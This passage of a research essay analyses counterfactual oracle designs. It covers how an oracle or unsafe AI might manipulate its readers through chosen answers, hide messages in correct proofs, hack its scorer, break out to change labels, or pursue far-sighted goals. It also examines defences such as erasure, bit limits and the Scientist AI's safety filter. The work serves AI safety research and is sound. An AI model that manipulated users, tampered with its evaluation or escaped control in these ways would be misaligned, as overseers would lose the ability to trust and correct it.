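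This doesn't remove cousin_it's milder problem, in which the oracle advises against the one action that would stop an unsafe AI. If people choose a different action after an erasure, the AI takes over and can give that action a perfect score. The oracle then predicts the highest score for an action that lets the AI take over, and recommends it to people who do read the answer.

### What makes a list safe

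Armstrong and O'Rourke require that no output on the oracle's list might lead to its escape. To allow general answers, they suggest estimating K, the length of the shortest harmful message, and permitting only messages shorter than that. But a list that meets this condition can still contain bad advice. "Fund project B" won't free an oracle, though it may be the worst project available. If a manipulator picks the worst option on the list, people are protected only if every option is acceptable to them.

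People also have to write the list themselves. In another *Contest* entry, three counterfactual oracles draft international agreements and a low-bandwidth oracle picks one. The final choice carries less than two bits, but an unsafe AI could have written all three drafts.

Two answers from a safe list may still be dangerous together. Armstrong and O'Rourke's remedy, rewarding one oracle before running the next, works because each oracle cares only about its own episode. Simulators and unsafe AIs are not limited in this way. If the shortest harmful message is 200 bits long, about 25 characters, a manipulator who controls 10 bits per answer can deliver it in 20 answers (own arithmetic), even if every oracle is honest and nobody colludes. A limit on bits would therefore have to cover everything people learn from oracles, including Bob's. That would be hard to enforce and would use up the budget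 quickly.

A *Contest* entry on mathematical questions tries to get longer answers out of the same small budget. Many different proofs of a theorem are correct, and Armstrong pointed out in the thread that someone could hide a message in a correct proof by adding unnecessary steps. The entry starts from a default distribution q over all the correct answers, under which longer ones are less likely. The oracle must prove to a simple checking program that its own distribution p satisfies

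p(x) ≤ c · q(x)

for every answer x. If c = 1, it can only draw from the default distribution, and its one bit of influence is whether it answers at all. Each doubling of c adds a bit. If harmful proofs have a probability of one in a million by default, c = 8 limits them to eight in a million, whoever is trying to send one (own arithmetic).

The method needs a mathematical definition of a correct answer, so it can't be used for forecasts. Raising c until the oracle answers is also risky, because an oracle that cooperates with its later selves would refuse until people had given it more influence. The method also assumes that a typical correct answer is safe. The entry's author doubts this when the question asks for a program that predicts a sequence well. Manipulative hypotheses are programs of that kind.

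## Does the problem arise for oracles trained as neural networks?

The problem does arise for neural networks, but some manipulators are more plausible than others. A network that predicts what people will write next year has to predict who will be writing, and the writer could be an unsafe AI. Simulators are a smaller worry, because reasoning about them doesn't make a network's answers more accurate during training. Training may also produce a network that pursues something other than accuracy on the current question, a danger that an idealised oracle doesn't face.

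### Erasure as a training procedure

In *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Wei Dai describes four features of the machine learning form of the design, one of which is supervised training. In supervised training, a program compares the network's answer with the label and adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the error. Dai considers this safer than rewarding the network for whatever works, which gives it more room to cheat.

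The labels must also be independent of the network, so its answer stays in protected storage until the label exists. The network keeps learning while people use it, so it can adjust when the world changes. Dai warns that a network built with current methods might perform very badly, possibly in a malign way, until it has adjusted. A random draw, called the erasure event, picks the training questions.

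Christiano had already proposed the same draw as a way to supervise machines. *Human in counterfactual loop* concerns systems that trade assets, operate heavy machinery or fight wars, and make too many decisions for people to check. Whenever such a system needs guidance, it flips a biased coin that comes up heads with a probability of, say, 0.001%. It consults a person only on heads, and the person can take hours to reply. Whichever way the coin lands, the system acts on its prediction of what the person would say if it came up heads. If 5,000 machines each make 100 decisions a day, one overseer gets about five questions a day (own arithmetic). The Future of Life Institute's *Counterfactual Human Oversight* describes Christiano's proposed project to study the idea, which had a recommended grant of $50,000.

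The system predicts what a person would write in a rare world, so it has the same weakness as an oracle that predicts Alice's message to her past self. If a hostile AI would control the overseer's account whenever the coin came up heads, the system would follow that AI's instructions on all its other decisions too. Christiano doesn't claim that the method stops a machine from cutting its overseer out. He says any form of oversight has to make that impossible or, more likely, give the machine no motive to do it.

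In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano argues that counterfactual oversight is close to normal practice. Developers usually collect labelled examples, train a system and then deploy it. This can go wrong if the world changes, or if the examples contain patterns that don't hold elsewhere. The usual remedies are to keep collecting data and to make the training examples resemble real use, ideally by randomly sampling the questions people actually ask. Christiano's version differs only in choosing the sample after the system has answered. He thinks it is overkill in most cases, and would be surprised if researchers ever needed a cryptographically secure random generator for it. He values it as a check on whether supervised learning could still work for very powerful systems.

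### What the random draw guarantees

Let x be a question and o the network's answer. If the network can't predict the draw, then

P(x, o | E) = P(x, o | not E).

The erased answers are therefore a fair sample of the ones people read.

The strength of this guarantee depends on how many answers the scorer checks. Suppose people ask 100,000 questions, the device erases 1,000 answers, and none of those is harmful. At the 95% confidence level, the true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as 0.3%, or about 300 of the 99,000 answers that people read. To show with the same confidence that fewer than one in 99,000 answers is harmful, people would need about 300,000 erased answers, all harmless, which would take 30 million questions at the same erasure rate (own arithmetic). Even that wouldn't rule out a manipulator who targets one question.

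All the labels come from the unread world. Research on performative prediction, in which predictions change what they predict, usually focuses on the read world. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the field as a search for models that do well on the data their own deployment produces. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) find a trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it. In their worst case, the people in the sample behave as predicted while the wider population does the opposite, so the predictions look more accurate on the sample than they are for the population. Training only on erased predictions avoids this distortion because those predictions had no effect, but the network then learns nothing about the effects its predictions have when they are read.

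### Rare feedback and zero rewards

Michaël Trazzi objected that the derivation of the honest answer assumes an oracle that already maximises its reward. A real network has to learn from a record of questions, answers and rewards, and if erasure is rare, nearly every reward is zero. He worried that learning would be extremely slow and that the network might learn the wrong thing from the zeros. A network trying answers at random early in training might also produce an escape message.

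The zero rewards given when there is no erasure do matter if the learning method treats them as scores, because zero is a perfect score under the reward −(o − F)². Suppose the learner keeps an average reward for each answer it has tried, and the erasure probability is 1%. After 50 tries of an answer, there is a 61% chance that it has never been erased, which leaves it with a perfect average of zero. An honest forecast with a squared error of 25 and one erasure in 50 tries has an average of −0.5, so the learner ranks the never-erased answer higher (own arithmetic). With enough tries the ranking corrects itself, because rare erasure shrinks every answer's expected reward by the same factor.

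Dai suggested skipping the update whenever the answer isn't erased, and Trazzi agreed that this would solve the problem. Supervised training does this automatically, since the network can't learn from a question that has no label.

Another participant thought the chance of the oracle producing an escape message at random was infinitesimal, and saw nothing in training that would push it towards one. If the shortest harmful message is 200 bits long, a random 200-bit output has less than a 1 in 10^60 chance of matching it (own arithmetic). Even a very small erasure probability can be far greater than that.

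A more practical remedy for slow learning is to train the network on existing data first and use erasures only to adjust it later. Trazzi accepted that this should work, but he thought it left little original in the design. However, *Underspecification of Oracle AI* points out that past data contain no cases where the oracle's own prediction affected the outcome. A network that predicts the read world therefore fits them as well as one that predicts the unread world, and only the erasures can distinguish between them. If the network forecasts the self-confirming profit of 10.5 and the device erases the answer, the company earns 6 and the squared error is about 20 (own arithmetic). A few such cases should be enough for a question like this one, as long as the oracle's operators keep making erasures after the initial training.

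### A scorer that has to resist a superintelligence

Alex Turner thought the design had only moved the difficulty into the scorer. The scorer is a physical machine in the same world as the oracle, so people need a box and a scorer that a superintelligence can't break. People also can't check the hidden answers for attacks, because the design forbids them to read those answers. Turner asked why anyone should assume they could shut down an oracle after giving it time to think.

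Dai replied that the scorer could be very simple. It would store the answer with minimal processing and then use a distance formula to compare it with a label that people had produced independently. He asked whether this would at least make the risk much smaller than if people saw the answer before producing the label.

Christiano's reply was that gradient descent doesn't optimise for hacking the scorer. Gradient descent, the standard way of training a network, uses the formula for the error to calculate how a small change in each parameter would change the error, then adjusts the parameters to reduce it. The formula contains the answer and the label but no term for whether the answer makes the scorer malfunction, so training doesn't steer the network towards answers that do. This defence is weaker for a network that learns from rewards, because that kind of training strengthens whatever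 behaviour came before a high recorded reward.

A network could still attack the scorer if it had acquired a goal that made this worthwhile. Christiano accepted that training would not remove this behavior, because a network that hacked its error down to zero would stop changing. He added that the same is true of a network that tampers with its training in any other way or copies itself to another machine. He considered this a question of inner alignment, the problem of getting a trained system to pursue the objective its training was meant to give it.

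### What the trained network pursues

Dai considered what goal a network would have to have if training gave it one of its own. If its goal is a low recorded error, it has a reason to hack the scorer. If its goal is a small actual gap between its answer and the label, a false record would not help, but it could close the gap by breaking out of its box and changing the label. Developers therefore need a network that aims to close the gap but behaves as if it had no influence over the label.

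These networks give the same answers in every training episode where nobody breaks out or tampers with the scorer, so training with more erasures can't distinguish them. Dai called the safe one "a rather unnatural kind of agent" and asked whether training could realistically produce it. Nobody in the thread answered. Even the safe network would output a label that simulators or an unsafe AI had chosen, because it ignores only its own influence.

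The network should also optimise only for the current question. A commenter named Ofer described a training method that would reliably fail to produce such a network. After each episode, the method keeps the network unchanged if it succeeded and randomises all its parameters if it failed. If run for long enough, this leaves a network that succeeds in every future episode, possibly because it influences those episodes to make success easier. Dai thought gradient descent would behave differently, because it follows the error on the current question and so moves away from parameters that do worse on this question to do better on later ones. Ofer agreed, but thought his argument might still apply to evolutionary methods.

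Evan Hubinger wasn't reassured, arguing that networks that care about later episodes may be simpler or easier for training to find, even if nothing rewards that concern. Dai suggested that gradient descent would gradually reduce how far ahead the network looks. Hubinger pointed out that reinforcement learning discounts later rewards within an episode and ignores rewards after it ends, and said an agent might naturally plan past that point. Dai answered that an oracle trained on single questions has no steps within an episode, and so no such planning to extend.

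Dai's argument looks stronger for an oracle that only answers questions. But gradient descent can remove a far-sighted goal only if the goal makes the network's answers worse during training. If the network answered accurately while it waited for a better opportunity, gradient descent would have no extra error to correct.

*Underspecification of Oracle AI* suggests that a far-sighted oracle might seek a rapid stream of easy questions to maximise its total accuracy, or try to avoid further questions to minimise its total error. One commenter thought oracles would obviously be short-sighted by default. One of the post's writers replied that this was more likely than not, but that training has no gradient towards it and nobody could yet guarantee or test for it. The post's argument about honesty is more hopeful. A network has to calculate its probabilities before it can report them, so reporting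 them is a simpler policy than doing further calculation to game the score, which would bring no gain in training.

Caring only about the current question may not be enough either. Ofer suggested that an oracle might cause many copies of itself to be run, each with the correct answer already stored, because this would make it more likely that it was one of those copies. Christiano replied that training would penalise this behaviour if it appeared in the training episodes.

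Dai's other concern, which he named "safe approximation", is that a network too weak to predict a person exactly might in effect predict a human-like agent with non-human values. Christiano had been more optimistic in *Human in counterfactual loop*, where he expected a weak predictor to miss things a human overseer would catch but not to have different preferences. They disagree about what the errors would look like. Scattered errors would make some of the network's instructions too cautious and others too bold, but if the network approximates the overseer with an agent that wants something else, the errors will all favour what that agent wants.

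### Can a network hold a manipulative hypothesis?

A network doesn't contain a list of hypotheses with a weight for each, and it can't run most of the programs that the universal prior covers. A network with a billion parameters performs roughly two billion multiplications and additions for each word or piece of a word it produces (own arithmetic). That is far too little computation to simulate a universe until life evolves, although the description of that universe would easily fit in the network. The network would instead have to reason about the universe's inhabitants, as Kosoy expects a very capable AI to do.

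Training gives a network little reason to consider simulators. Until the simulators intervene, their hypothesis makes the same predictions as the honest one, so a network that worked out what they wanted would use parameters and computation without reducing its error. But a network that has learned to reason well for other purposes could still apply that skill to simulators, as Matolcsi's oracle does. Christiano thinks it is possible, but unlikely, that his own argument is correct for the advanced AI systems people will end up building.

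The hypothesis that an unsafe AI will exist in the oracle's own future is much more ordinary, because a network can learn about such AIs from forecasts, fiction, news and AI-written text.

A network's limited size protects people in one respect, because it can't write a message more persuasive than its abilities allow. This protection weakens as networks improve, although stronger networks are also less likely to make the scattered errors that come from poor approximation.

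### Prompts in place of erasures

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023) applies the worry about hostile AI authors to language models. It treats a language model as a predictor of text and the prompt as evidence about the world the text comes from. It recommends prompts that make a human author likely and a hostile AI author unlikely, for example by asking for text from a time or a world with less advanced AI. Hubinger and colleagues thought prediction posed the easiest inner alignment problem they knew of because it is such a simple objective.

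A prompt can describe a world in which nobody reads the answer. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* mentions this as another possible way to get a counterfactual oracle, if the model generalises as hoped. But if the answers to such prompts are never scored, the network learns nothing from them about what that world is like. An erasure produces a real outcome from a world where the answer goes unread, so the network can learn from its mistakes.

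The advice also suits a pure predictor better than a modern assistant. Developers often train language models further by rewarding answers people like. Bengio and colleagues argue that this explicitly rewards outputs for their effects on the people judging them, which creates the incentive that erasure removes. They also think learning to predict human text can teach a model to imitate human drives such as self-preservation.

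### Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues' alternative is the Scientist AI, whose central part, the Predictor, estimates the probability that a statement is true.

The design first sorts the training data into facts and communication acts. "The Earth orbits the Sun" can count as a fact, but most text becomes a record that somebody said something, with the source and date. If a hostile AI wrote that a machine was safe, the Predictor would learn that someone made the claim and separately estimate whether it was true. This helps when Alice asks whether something is true, but not when she asks what somebody will write next week, since the correct answer may still be the hostile AI's message. Bengio and colleagues give requirements for the sorting step but not a finished algorithm.

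The Predictor then learns to approximate the Bayesian posterior obtained by updating a prior on those data. People may include the effects of its published answers in the data for a later training run, but not for the current one. Its answers can therefore influence what a later Predictor learns, much as one oracle's forecast can reach another oracle through its effects on the world.

Published predictions count as interventions. For a question about y in context x, the system looks for a value q such that

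q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y | x) = q)),

where Q is the Predictor, Q̃ is what the system publishes, and do( ) means that something outside the model sets the value. The published figure therefore has to be self-confirming. For the company in Armstrong and O'Rourke's experiment, it would be 10.5, where a counterfactual oracle answers 6 (own arithmetic). If several values qualify, separate code chooses among them by rules that people can inspect.

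The same notation can express the counterfactual oracle's question. Because the system has the option of publishing no prediction, Alice could ask for the probability of y given do(Q̃ = no prediction). The Predictor would then treat the silence as an intervention, so simulators who force erasures would gain no weight from it, though they would keep their initial weight (own derivation).

### Where a manipulative hypothesis fits in

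Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would raise the odds of a chosen harm too far even behind a safety filter:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

They group all possible Predictors into bands by training error. R is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that fraction. If one Predictor in a billion is dangerous and training multiplies the fraction by at most 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million (own arithmetic). They argue that R is tiny because serious harm takes many coordinated errors, and that C is small because nothing in training rewards those errors.

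The proof measures errors against the ideal posterior, so if that posterior gives a lot of weight to simulators, a Predictor that reports their choices isn't making an error. Bengio and colleagues assume that the ideal posterior is safe behind the filter, and exclude cases where someone has engineered the prior or the data to steer people towards harm. Simulators who control the oracle's observations would be engineering the data in this way. The paper suggests a prior that favours short descriptions, as the universal prior does, and requires every causal model it considers to have a weight above zero. Armstrong's remedy of giving simulations zero weight would break this requirement, unless the designers excluded simulations from the set of models.

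The formal test for a Predictor without preferences doesn't detect simulators either. In one of the paper's examples, a number z starts at 0 and moves up or down by one at each step. If the published forecast of an upward step is between 25% and 75%, it becomes the true probability. Every forecast in that range is correct, so a Predictor that preferred one outcome could steer z without making an error. The test requires the forecast of an upward step at z to equal the forecast of a downward step at −z. A Predictor that always pushes z towards 10 fails because it forecasts mostly upward steps at both 5 and −5, but one that pulls z towards 0 passes, which Bengio and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. They also prove that the ideal posterior always passes, even if manipulative hypotheses have most of the weight, because the test is defined relative to the prior.

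The safety filter may offer better protection. The Predictor estimates how much publishing an answer would raise the chance of harm, and the system withholds the answer if the increase is too large. Suppose the chance of harm is 1% without publication. Under the honest hypothesis, publishing a certain message would raise it to 50%, while under the simulators' hypothesis it would stay at 1%. If simulators have 10% of the weight, the estimate is still 45%, and they would need about 98% of the weight to bring it down to 2% (own arithmetic). So simulators with 10% of the weight could hardly hide an obvious danger, though they could nearly double a profit forecast. The filter is much weaker if the message looks harmless under the honest hypothesis too.

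*AI Safety* (2026) treats the Scientist AI as one of several layers of protection. For example, the Predictor might judge the risks when an AI agent proposes a software patch, while independent verification and operational controls cover the wider system. Using several layers seems sensible for an oracle too, because simulators who influence its answers could also influence its estimates of harm.

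### What the experiments cover

Nobody appears to have trained an oracle with erasures and then tested it against a manipulative hypothesis. Armstrong and O'Rourke's network learned from a formula for company profits, and its world contained no agents with goals.

The closest work tests whether training can stop predictors from exploiting their own influence. In *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), predictors compete in a zero-sum game, where one can gain only what another loses. Making the world easier to predict helps all competitors equally, so none gains by it. The method produced honest conditional predictions in a toy environment, and the paper calls for tests in more complex settings with real data. The method also assumes that all predictors have the same information. If they all gave simulators 10% of the weight, they would all make the same distorted forecast, and the competition wouldn't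 penalise any of them (own derivation).

Bengio and colleagues say several of their premises would need to be tested in any working Scientist AI, for instance by checking whether it distinguishes "somebody claimed this" from "this is true". They also suggest adapting an existing language model to their training method for comparison, although the Scientist AI itself would not start from one. These tests would show whether the Predictor understands its questions and reasons accurately, but they include no agents who select the data to influence its users.

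For a small first test of that kind, experimenters could train a network on data from two sources that agree on every question except one, include hints about which source controls the labels, and score a random 1% of the answers. They could then vary the hints and the erasure rate and measure how often the network follows the second source on the question where the sources differ. This would show how a network divides its confidence between explanations that fit the data equally well, but not whether a more capable network would come up with the second source by itself.
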